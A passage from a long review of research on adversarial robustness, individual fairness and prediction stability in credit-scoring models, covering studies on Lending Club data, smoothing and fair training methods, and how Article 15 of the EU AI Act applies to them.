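| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The five networks have similar results in the first column. Adversarial training greatly helped two of them, barely helped VIME and made STG worse. After it, TabNet no longer flagged any defaulters, even on unaltered applications.

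### The Lending Club study of September 2026

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested whether protecting a model against one attack also protects it against others. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network, and a transformer (the design behind language models) adapted to tables. They let the attacks change only details an applicant could plausibly misstate, namely income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

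Niewzwaag and colleagues used four attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise does not use the model's gradients. It picks about a tenth of the editable values at random, sets numbers to their minimum or maximum, and swaps categories for other valid ones. The researchers used it to represent clumsy manipulation or bad data.

The main measure is AUC, which is the same as the AUROC in the hospital tests. Here it is the chance that a borrower who repaid gets a better score than one who defaulted. The table shows results for logistic regression trained on unaltered loans, with about 62,600 applications in each test.

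| Test applications | AUC | Defaulters flagged | Repayers approved | Predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 75.8% | 83.9% | 17,453 |
| FGSM or PGD | 0.862 | 65.0% | 83.9% | 16,118 |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 56.2% | 83.9% | 15,042 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.861 | 73.7% | 80.6% | 18,817 |

FGSM and random noise lowered the AUC by almost the same amount but caused different errors. FGSM's crafted edits cut the number of predicted defaults by about 1,300, all of them real defaulters whom the model now classed as safe, which costs the lender money. Random noise, which represents accidental errors, mostly hurt good applicants. It raised the number of predicted defaults by about 1,400, mainly because the model rejected roughly 1,700 more people who would have repaid. DeepFool lowered the AUC less than FGSM did, although it caused the model to miss far more defaulters.

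Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. Niewzwaag and colleagues used the gradient attacks only on defaulters' forms, to make them look like repayers' forms, which is what a dishonest applicant would want. They applied noise to everyone's forms, and it could also swap postcodes and loan purposes, which the gradient attacks seem to have left unchanged.

The neural network and the transformer behaved much like logistic regression. Under FGSM, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.873, and the transformer's fell from 0.905 to 0.868.

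These small falls may not generalise. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study with loans from Prosper, another online lender, the neural network's score fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, while noise barely affected it (0.690). The gap between the two datasets on unaltered loans (0.90 against 0.70) is also suspicious. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many ready-made versions of the Lending Club data leak the outcome into the inputs, which makes prediction trivially easy. If that happened here, the models had information that real lenders don't have, and the gradient attacks may not have altered it.

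The edits are also less realistic than those in FraudBench. An attack could change each field by up to a tenth of its range, so if incomes ran up to $250,000, it could add $25,000. The stated debt-to-income ratio didn't have to match the stated income. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and don't fully capture what a borrower could get past a lender's checks.

### What adversarial training taught the models

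Niewzwaag and colleagues also trained versions of each kind of model on a mix of 80% unaltered and 20% attacked applications. The table gives the transformer's AUC.

| Attack used in training | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
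| All of them | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against either FGSM or noise didn't help against the other. A lender that tested its model only with the attack used in training would badly overestimate the model's protection. Training on a mixture gave the transformer the most even results.

The figure of 0.980 is too good, because it means that the model predicted defaults better when defaulters lied than when they told the truth. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the editable figures by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Only defaulters' forms carried this shift, so the model could identify defaulters by it. This would stop working if good borrowers also rounded up their incomes, or if defaulters varied the size of their lies. DeepFool's edits vary in size, and training against it produced a smaller gain that Niewzwaag and colleagues consider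 a real improvement.

They also conclude that the larger models became more robust without getting worse on unaltered applications. The AUC supports this, but the models' decisions on those applications changed. The transformer trained against FGSM flagged 68.4% of defaulters, down from 75.9%, and approved more of the repayers. A lender would have to readjust the cut-off before judging whether the new model was as good.

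An attack's success rate is easier to interpret when compared with that of random noise of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes this comparison on network data. In one test, crafted edits succeeded against XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, 64.7% of the time, while noise succeeded 26.1% of the time. Against another model, TabICL, noise succeeded nearly as often as crafted edits when the limit on the size of the changes was large, so that model has a stability problem even when nobody attacks it.

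### The applicants these attacks leave out

These experiments rarely test honest applicants who are nearly identical. Simonetto and colleagues attack only applications that an attacker would want to disguise, in this case loans that defaulted, and only those that the model classified correctly before the attack. If Ana and Ben are nearly identical applicants who would both repay, and the model rejects Ben, the experiment neither attacks Ben's application nor compares it with Ana's.

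Freezing the fields that applicants can't edit is right for a test of fraud, but it means the attack can miss similar people who get different decisions. Two honest applicants may differ slightly in the length of their credit history and get opposite decisions, and an attack that holds that length fixed will never find them. If the form takes a person's sex from an official record, that field is frozen too, so the attack won't find two applicants who differ only in sex and get different decisions.

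Accuracy under attack also doesn't give a rough estimate of how often similar honest applicants get different decisions. In the example with income and debt, Carl's attack raises his income and lowers his debt because that combination helps him most. A real applicant who earns $5,000 more than Carl may well owe $5,000 more too, and would score 0.63 rather than the 0.82 that the attack reaches. The search finds the worst case within the limit but doesn't estimate how common it is. To learn about similar applicants like Ana and Ben, a lender would have to find each honest applicant's nearest neighbours under a stated similarity metric and count how often their decisions differ.

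### When everybody knows the rule

Attack experiments usually treat the model as fixed and the attacker as an exception. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, instead assume that everyone responds to the decision rule and that the institution using it can plan for this. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chance of admission.

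They describe a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with details x then picks the details y that maximise

f(y) − cost of changing x into y

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant will change the form to get accepted if that costs less than 2. The institution wants a rule that still judges each applicant's original details correctly after everyone has responded to it. Hardt and colleagues show how to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, such as the price of the extra books. They also prove that, for general costs, finding even an approximate solution can be computationally intractable.

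A common response to gaming is to raise the cut-off. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people are qualified if they score 50 or more, and the institution publishes a cut-off of 52 to allow for gaming. It then makes no mistakes, but qualified people just above 50 have to make an extra effort to be accepted, only because others might cheat.

If the lender assumes that anybody can add 0.12 to a score, as Carl did, it might raise the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.92. Ana scores 0.81 on an honest form, so she would have to falsify it to get the loan she deserves. The higher cut-off is accurate only if honest applicants inflate their scores too, and those who answer truthfully can be refused loans they should get.

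The game also counts every change people make in response to the model as gaming. The correct answer depends only on their original details, so someone who really pays off a debt counts as no better a risk than before. Kireev and colleagues similarly count any affordable edit that changes the decision as an attack, even if the correct answer changes too, which makes sense for card fraud but not for lending.

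Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two responses by what happens to the outcome. Gaming changes the prediction only, while improvement changes the true outcome as well. For a whole rule, they measure

improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before

If 700 of 1,000 applicants would have repaid before the lender published its rule and 720 would afterwards, the improvement is two percentage points.

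As with gaming in the lender example, the difficulty is knowing which features cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues imagine a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages busywork if good programmers simply contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for finding rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causes and effects, so finding such rules is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

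Later work often assumes an answer to that question. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that people who change their features to ones associated with better outcomes actually get better outcomes. That is plausible for someone who earns a professional certificate, but less so for someone who lowers the balance on one credit card by moving it to another.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) lets applicants choose between manipulating and improving. In its model, a firm that anticipates their choice sets a stricter threshold, which leads both qualified and unqualified applicants to improve. A firm that ignores their choice and only equalises acceptance rates between groups can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. The stricter threshold still burdens applicants who were already qualified.

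Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend checking influential fields against outside records where possible. A payroll check, for example, makes it much harder to claim a false income and is very little trouble for an honest applicant. With that check in place, the lender has less reason to raise the cut-off for everyone.

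## Does work on one requirement deliver the other? Studies that measure both

The toy models in the theory section show that training a lender's model to resist doctored forms may neither bring Ana's and Ben's scores closer together nor make Ana's result less likely to change when the lender retrains. Such training could still help with real models, and several research groups have used tools built for one requirement to pursue the other.

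### Reading a metric off a finished model

Yeom and Fredrikson derive a similarity metric from a model instead of imposing one. They look for a minimal metric, meaning that the model is individually fair under it but not under any smaller metric of the same type. If any metric is allowed, the minimal one is the difference between the model's outputs for two people. Every model is fair under the metric built from its own outputs, so that metric is useless for judging a model. They therefore consider only metrics that give each feature a fixed weight.

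For a linear model, the weights are the sizes of the coefficients. Suppose a lender computes, with money in thousands of dollars,

score = 0.30 + 0.004 × income − 0.010 × debt

The minimal metric is then

distance = 0.004 × |income gap| + 0.010 × |debt gap|

Suppose two applicants' incomes differ by $5,000 and their debts by $2,000, so the distance between them is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Their scores differ by 0.04 if the applicant with the higher income also owes less, but are equal if that applicant owes more, because the effects cancel. The metric has to allow for the first case, so neither weight can be lower. A regulator can see from the weights that $1,000 of debt counts as much as $2,500 of income, and can object to that. A weight of zero on sex would show that the model doesn't use sex directly, though it might still use surrogates for it.

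### Averaging decisions over noise

A neural network has no such simple weights, so Yeom and Fredrikson choose the metric first and then alter the model to satisfy it. They use randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. The lender makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to the numbers in each, runs them all through the original model, and uses the share of approvals as the score.

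Suppose the original rule approves everyone who earns at least $40,000, and the regulator allows scores to differ by 0.01 per $1,000. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed score changes fastest at the cut-off, where its slope is

1 / (σ × √(2π))

Setting this to 0.01 gives a σ of about $39,900. Applicants on $39,900 and $40,100, who got opposite decisions under the original rule, now score 0.499 and 0.501. This requires so much noise that somebody on $80,000 scores only 0.84.

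When there are several features, each gets its own amount of noise, and a feature with a small weight in the metric gets a lot. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that the resulting score satisfies the metric for any original model.

This guarantee is the same for every applicant, whereas the robustness certificate that Cohen and colleagues (2019) introduced for smoothing varies between applicants. The certificate covers the majority decision among the noisy copies. In the income example, that decision stays the same if the applicant on $80,000 misstates their income by up to $40,000, but the applicant on $40,100 has a margin of only $100. If the lender approves everyone whose smoothed score is above 0.5, it approves the same people as before smoothing, so applicants just above and just below $40,000 still get different decisions.

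In practice the lender can only sample the noise. Yeom and Fredrikson used 100,000 noisy copies per person, which keeps any given pair within 0.01 of the bound with at least 99.98% probability.

The experiments used smoothed networks on four datasets, with weights proportional to those of a logistic regression trained on the same data. With Gaussian noise, the networks roughly matched or beat the logistic regression. On three of the datasets (census income, COMPAS, and a Chicago police list that scores people's risk of being involved in a shooting), even the unsmoothed network was within 1.5 percentage points of logistic regression, so there was little reason to choose a network over the simpler model. The clear gain was in detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, where logistic regression reached 82.2% accuracy and some smoothed networks came within 0.2 points of the unsmoothed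 network's 96.6%.

Those accuracy figures use majority decisions, to which the fairness guarantee doesn't apply. The experiments also didn't include attacks.

Smoothing can also change who gets approved. Suppose a rule approves only applicants whose repayments would take between 20% and 30% of their income, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even for an applicant in the middle of the band, only 38% of the noisy copies stay inside it, so the majority vote rejects everyone. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports a related effect on real datasets, where increasing the noise let the certificates cover larger changes but made accuracy more unequal between classes.

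### Training against changes that should not matter

Adversarial training can also target unfairness directly if the developer changes which edits the attack may make. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, did this with a method called SenSR. For each training record, it searches for the altered record that maximises

error at the altered record − λ × (distance from the original)²

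The distance ignores directions that the developer has declared irrelevant, such as sex, so the search can move along them without penalty. Moving in any other direction incurs a penalty controlled by λ. The model then trains on the altered records with their original labels. For census data, Yurochkin and colleagues declared three directions irrelevant: the entry for sex, the entry for race, and the combination of other features that best predicts sex, which covers some of its surrogates.

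The first test used a network that rates words as positive or negative. People's names should not affect the rating. The gaps in the table are differences in average rating, measured in logits, between typically White and typically Black names, between female and male names, and between a sentence about Italian food and the same sentence about Mexican food.

| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
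|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust to changes in any direction | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| SenSR | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The middle row comes close to showing whether robustness work delivers stability across people. General robustness training removed between 45% and 75% of each gap, so it did help, but much less than SenSR, which targets the irrelevant directions and removed at least 94%. That targeting can also be too narrow. When the researchers gave SenSR the exact names they would later test, the race gap fell further, to 0.11, but the cuisine gap was 1.11.

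One test on the census data changed "husband" to "wife" and measured how often the predicted income bracket changed. It changed for 15.2% of people under ordinary training and 6.6% under SenSR. SenSR also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, from 82.9% to 78.9%.

These are small networks from 2019, and the results matter now mainly because later methods build on the idea. SenSR spreads one budget for alterations over the whole dataset, so it detects unfairness only in aggregate and could miss one badly treated applicant. The researchers also did not test whether a model trained this way resists somebody like Carl, who edits the figures for debts and years in a job.

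### Adding cause and effect

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, pursue both aims in one training procedure. They start from a causal model of how the features affect one another. Suppose that, in this model, being male adds four hours to a person's working week. A woman who works 36 hours then has a "counterfactual twin", a man who works 40. They treat twins as being at distance zero, and count a person as similar to her if that person is within a small distance of either her or her twin.

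A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for this distance gives twins the same score and also limits how much small edits can change the score. Neither property alone guarantees the condition. The training method, CAPIFY, adds penalties for errors on the worst-treated twin and for sensitivity to small edits. The table compares CAPIFY with ordinary training and with standard adversarial training, using results averaged over 100 seeds.

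| Data | Training | Accuracy | Twin gets a different decision | Small edit changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Ordinary | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| Census income | Adversarial | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| Census income | CAPIFY | 78% | 3% | 5% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68% | 17% | 4% |
| COMPAS | Adversarial | 68% | 14% | 4% |
| COMPAS | CAPIFY | 63% | 1% | 4% |
| Partly simulated loans | Ordinary | 85% | 35% | 23% |
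| Partly simulated loans | Adversarial | 81% | 27% | 16% |
| Partly simulated loans | CAPIFY | 70% | 22% | 14% |

On the two real datasets, standard adversarial training did little to reduce the differences between twins. CAPIFY removed most of those differences but did not make the models more robust to small edits, which already rarely changed a decision. On the loan data, adversarial training achieved more than half of CAPIFY's improvement on both measures and lowered accuracy by four points, compared with 15 for CAPIFY. A lender with those results might reasonably prefer adversarial training.

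The twins are only as accurate as the causal model, and a lender can seldom check whether sex adds four hours to a person's week. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties encourage fairness but do not guarantee it.

### Correct answers and equal answers

For models that read text, *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines the two requirements into one, called robust individual fairness. The model must give the correct answer for a text, for versions that differ only in sensitive words such as "he" and "she", and for every rewording that preserves the meaning. If the same answer is correct for two versions and each prediction is within ε of it, the predictions are within 2ε of each other. Robustness that covers both versions therefore ensures a form of individual fairness, but a robustness test that attacks only the original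 text does not show that the model has it.

Their search tool, RIFair, first swaps the sensitive words and then looks for damaging synonyms in each version separately. It might change "talk" to "discuss" in the man's text and to "chat" in the woman's. A language model proposes the synonyms, and a second model keeps those for which the original and changed phrases imply each other. The table shows how often the search succeeded on short biographies labelled by profession, averaged over four models. Li and colleagues then retrained the models on examples that RIFair had made from 1,000 training texts.

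| Failure | Original text | Counterpart | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust but biased | Correct | Wrong | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| Unrobust but fair | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Unrobust and biased | Wrong | Correct | 31.5% | 15.5% |

(The rates come from three separate searches, so they are not shares of one total.)

A test that only compares the two versions misses the most common failure, in which the model is wrong about both. The two kinds of biased failure differ only in which text the tester calls the original, and a robustness test of both versions would catch them equally well. The result is therefore a good reason to attack both versions in each pair, but weaker evidence that robustness testing overlooks something fundamental.

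Many of the failures labelled "biased" required a difference in wording as well as in gender. When Li and colleagues forced RIFair to use the same synonyms in both versions, "robust but biased" failures fell from 18.0% to 7.9% in that comparison, and "unrobust and biased" ones fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. They present the higher rates as an advantage of searching each version separately. A tester could find out how much gender contributes by running the same search on two identical texts about a man.

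The results also depend heavily on how the tester defines "same meaning". On census records written out as sentences, the models withstood 69.4% of RIFair's searches, but 51.3% with a looser filter that accepted words with similar numerical representations. The looser filter allowed replacements such as "Guangzhou" for "China", so some of the extra failures may have been reasonable responses to a changed fact.

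Li and colleagues also stress that the models rank differently on each measure. DistilBERT came first on robustness and last on the joint measure. However, the four models' scores were within two percentage points on robustness and within one on fairness, so those two rankings could easily change with another set of texts. All four are small models of types introduced in 2021 or earlier.

### Equal error rates and easier attacks

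Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, report a direct conflict between fairness and robustness. They use a form of group fairness that requires a model to have the same error rate for every group.

Their simplest case has one feature and two groups, and a person's group is also the correct answer. Suppose defaulters' financial strength averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and repayers' averages 1 with a standard deviation of 3. With equal numbers of each, their formulas give these results.

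| | Most accurate cut-off (0.49) | Equal-error cut-off (−0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 6.8% | 30.9% |
| Repayers rejected | 43.3% | 30.9% |
| People classified correctly but within 0.2 of the cut-off | 2.8% | 4.9% |

The most accurate cut-off misclassifies many more repayers than defaulters because repayers' finances vary more. Equalising the errors means lowering the cut-off into the range where defaulters are most concentrated, so a change of 0.2 could then reverse more people's correct decisions. Training for robustness raises the cut-off, away from that range.

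Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that classify faces, clothes and everyday objects. The more strongly they enforced equal error rates, the closer the average image was to the decision boundary, and the share of images classified correctly until attacked rose by up to 9%. Limiting how much any single mistake counts in training reduced the conflict, because a few badly misclassified images far from the boundary no longer pulled it towards the other images. They didn't test tabular data about applicants, and for clothes and objects the groups were just the classes being predicted.

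This conflict doesn't extend to stability across people, because error rates are averages, and a model can equalise them while making opposite decisions for applicants who differ only in sex. In Yurochkin and colleagues' tests on the census data, a method that targets group fairness more than halved the typical gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified members of each income bracket, from 0.179 to 0.082. But the share of people whose prediction depended on whether they were listed as "husband" or "wife" rose from 15.2% to 19.3%.

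Robustness training can also widen differences between groups. According to *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), adversarial training usually affects a model's classes unequally. A lender that adopts it should therefore recheck error rates by group.

### Do robust models agree more after a rebuild?

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether work on one requirement delivers the other, and the closest ones use images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers trained to withstand changes of increasing size. The more robust the models were, the less they agreed with one another on ordinary images.

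Lower accuracy could explain part of this disagreement, because robust training usually makes models less accurate, and less accurate models can disagree on more inputs. But Klabunde and colleagues found that highly robust models agreed much less than their accuracy allowed. Their comparison also included networks of different designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

Yet robust networks are more alike in other ways. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarial training makes networks with different seeds and designs more similar in which changes to an image they ignore. Klabunde and colleagues also found more similar internal representations on one large photo collection, though not consistently on two smaller ones. They traced the disagreement in predictions to the last layer, which turns the representation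 into a decision, and retraining only that layer raised agreement. Two models can apparently ignore the same details and still classify some images differently.

In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) studied models rebuilt after a much smaller change, to a single training record. Adversarial training made predictions about people more likely to change. According to the conference abstract, randomised smoothing has the opposite effect, but according to the July 2021 version of the paper, it tends to have no effect.

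Smoothing might not do much to make two models' decisions agree. For a simple income rule, it narrows the gap between the models' scores but doesn't move either model's cut-off, so an applicant whose income lies between the two cut-offs still gets opposite decisions.

Other work uses local stability to predict which people are at risk instead of trying to change the model. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, take one model and sample points around a person's record in the model's internal representation. They then compute

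local stability = average neighbour score − average |own score − neighbour score|

Suppose two applicants both score 0.90. The first has neighbours who score 0.88, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90, so the measure is 0.89. The second has neighbours who score 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50, so the measure is 0.475. In experiments with language models adapted to six tabular datasets, including credit and income, the measure predicted agreement among retrained models better than the score alone did.

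*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) extends the idea to groups of models, with doubtful cases sent to a human. Compared with a single model, a group left substantially fewer wrong predictions unchecked and sent moderately more cases for review.

These results are compatible with the image studies. People whose data fall in a region where a model is smooth are more likely to keep their prediction when the developer retrains it, but this doesn't imply that making the whole model smoother will lead the retrained model to give the same predictions.

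Robustness can also change when a model is rebuilt. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares digit classifiers that differ only in their seed. The standard deviation was 0.057% for accuracy and 28.9% for certified robustness. The study covers few seeds and only 100 inputs, but the difference is large. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an update can improve average robustness and still leave the new model vulnerable to some attacks that the old one resisted. To limit this, it constrains the new model during training on the examples where the old model resisted attack, much as churn methods protect the old model's correct answers.

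A lender could instead train many equally accurate models and pick one that does well on every requirement. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports that sets of equally accurate small decision trees contained robust models, fair models and stable models. The study evaluated each property separately, so it does not show whether any single tree had all three.

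### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether robust training makes decisions about applicants more stable, researchers could combine methods that already exist:

1. Draw 100 bootstrap samples of loan records and give each its own seed. On every sample, train an ordinary model, an adversarially trained one, a smoothed one and a SenSR model. Repeat with the records fixed and only the seed varying.
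2. Train the robust models at several strengths, and compare each with ordinary models of the same accuracy, for example ones whose training stopped early. Set every cut-off so that all models approve the same share of applicants.
3. Score the same held-out applicants with every model. Count how often two rebuilds disagree about a person, how often an honest applicant and their nearest neighbour get different decisions, and how often the strongest attack on the editable fields succeeds.

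The matching in step 2 matters most. Without it, a robust method could look unstable just because it is less accurate, or stable just because it approves nearly everyone. For the smoothed models, the researchers should also reuse the same random noise, or sampling error would count as disagreement.

If adversarial training cut successful attacks but left the other two counts unchanged, a lender would have to work on each requirement separately. If all three counts fell at equal accuracy, the lender could get some stability from its fraud defences. Results may differ between lenders, as they did between Ehyaei and colleagues' census and loan data, so the experiment would need several datasets. The scale is manageable, since Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,000 models for their study of medical images.

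## What law and standards require

From December 2027, European Union law will require models that score people for loans and jobs to resist inputs designed to cause errors. It will not clearly require them to give near-identical people near-identical predictions, or to keep a person's prediction the same after retraining.

Both points follow from Article 15 of the AI Act, a 2024 law that places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk systems listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, as Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) point out in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor. Article 15 therefore covers the model that scores Ana, but it may not cover a separate model that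 looks for doctored forms like Carl's.

Most of the duties apply to the company that develops a system (the provider), and fewer apply to the company that uses it (the deployer). A lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

### What Article 15 covers

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires the systems it covers to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The words "in those respects" tie consistency to these three levels, and the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. On the natural reading, a credit model performs consistently if it is 90% accurate at launch and after every update, even if each update changes the decision for 7% of applicants. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness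 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that the Act does not define "consistent", so a court or a standard could still give the word a stricter meaning.

The fourth paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Inconsistencies here are disturbances that a system has to withstand, so the word doesn't create a duty to give consistent answers. Some of the instability described in earlier sections fits the paragraph. A rounding error that flips a decision on one graphics processor is an error within the system, and an applicant who enters a monthly income in the box for yearly income introduces an error from outside. A random seed fits less well, because it takes effect before anyone uses the system, and neither of the two models that different seeds could produce is faulty.

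The paragraph suggests technical redundancy as a remedy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A lender could argue that using a group of models counts as redundancy if a human reviews the cases on which they disagree. An ordinary backup server would keep the lending service running but would not help Ben.

The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers attacks, including poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Carl's form matches that description. But the paragraph opens by referring to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and the lender invited Carl, a customer, to fill in the form, though not to falsify it. The wording doesn't make clear whether an applicant who lies counts as an unauthorised third party.

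Nolte and colleagues read the robustness paragraph as covering unintentional disturbances and the cybersecurity paragraph as covering intentional ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) instead describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working when people deliberately try to bypass a system's safeguards, and treats non-adversarial robustness separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts data drift, attacks and component failures under one heading. The text of Article 15 supports Nolte and colleagues, since adversarial examples appear only in the cybersecurity paragraph. When a lender files its evidence, a test with crafted applications therefore supports a claim under the fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, but does little to support one under the fourth, on robustness, even if the lender's engineers call it a robustness test.

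Article 15 does not require near-identical people to be treated alike. The table shows which tests would give evidence of compliance with Article 15.

| Duty | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy, declared in the instructions for use | Error rates on held-out cases, with margins of error | Which people get the errors |
| Consistent performance over the lifecycle | The same error rates on new outcomes and after every update | Decisions that change while accuracy stays the same |
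| Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Typing errors, missing fields, failed components and a change of hardware, with a count of changed decisions | Different decisions for similar people whose forms are correct |
| Control of feedback loops, for systems that keep learning | Loans to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, to compare their repayments with the predictions | Instability with other causes |
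| Resilience to attack | Several strong attacks that change only editable fields and keep the form valid, plus poisoned training records | Different decisions for similar honest applicants |

The feedback test is necessary because a lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't use its later data to correct a wrongful rejection.

Existing checklists focus on the system as a whole. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page calls for documented error rates, reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, and cybersecurity tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the data, and deliberate faults in a realistic environment. A lender could do all of this without comparing its decisions about Ana before and after an update. Adding that comparison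 would take little extra work, since the lender has to test the new version anyway.

### Similar people in discrimination law

Outside Article 15, European law contains something like individual fairness. In a 2007 judgment that Chhun and colleagues quote, the European Court of Human Rights described discrimination as treating "persons in relevantly similar situations" differently "without an objective and reasonable justification".

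Discrimination law bears only a limited resemblance to the condition of Dwork and colleagues. It protects people against different treatment on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin or age, but lets a lender distinguish between applicants by objective and relevant criteria. Chhun and colleagues give income and indebtedness as examples. Ben, who earns $200 less than Ana, would therefore have a weak case under these rules. A woman would have a much stronger case if the lender rejected her but would approve an otherwise identical man, and a search for discriminatory pairs would produce direct evidence for it.

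A pair search isn't enough to detect indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts some people at a particular disadvantage. A lender has to compare results between groups of real applicants. Chhun and colleagues call the practice of leaving sensitive entries out of models largely obsolete, because other entries can act as surrogates for them.

Article 10 of the AI Act adds a duty to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and to take measures against them. Although the wording refers to data, Chhun and colleagues argue that the duty can only concern a system's outputs, or the resulting decisions, because it is about the effects of using the system. This reading is sensible because two models trained on the same data can treat the same applicant differently. Under this reading, both the pair search and group error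 rates would be relevant evidence.

Such comparisons can require data that the lender is not normally allowed to use. European data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, with few exceptions, but treats sex and age as ordinary personal data. The AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when they need it to find and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act to extend this exception to deployers and to other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore run its own tests for surrogates of ethnic origin, within those limits.

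### The words "specific persons"

Frohnapfel and colleagues find a basis for individual stability in the Act's rules on documentation. A provider must give authorities information about a system's "degrees of accuracy for specific persons" as well as its overall accuracy. The provider must also tell deployers, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific persons.

Frohnapfel and colleagues begin their argument with the word "accuracy". In its request for standards, the Commission explained that the word means a system's ability to do its task, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that providers also have to consider performance for individuals. They argue that if equally good models disagree about an applicant, those models can't make a reliable prediction about that applicant. They therefore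 recommend that providers give deployers a tool that calculates a conflict ratio for every applicant.

But both provisions continue with the words "or groups of persons", which Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out of their quotations. Nolte and colleagues quote the phrase in full and connect it with error rates for groups. On that reading, a provider would report how often its model is wrong about, say, applicants under 25, but nothing about Ana in particular.

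Three points support the group reading. The provider writes the documentation before the system goes on sale, when it can't know who will apply. The provisions refer to the persons on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which suggests kinds of people rather than particular individuals. Measuring a degree of accuracy normally requires many cases, because a single yes-or-no prediction about Ana is either right or wrong.

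The phrase "specific persons" may not cover every loan applicant. The best argument that it does is that it must add something to "groups of persons", or the drafters would not have needed both. But it would also add something if it referred only to systems made for known individuals, such as software adjusted to one patient.

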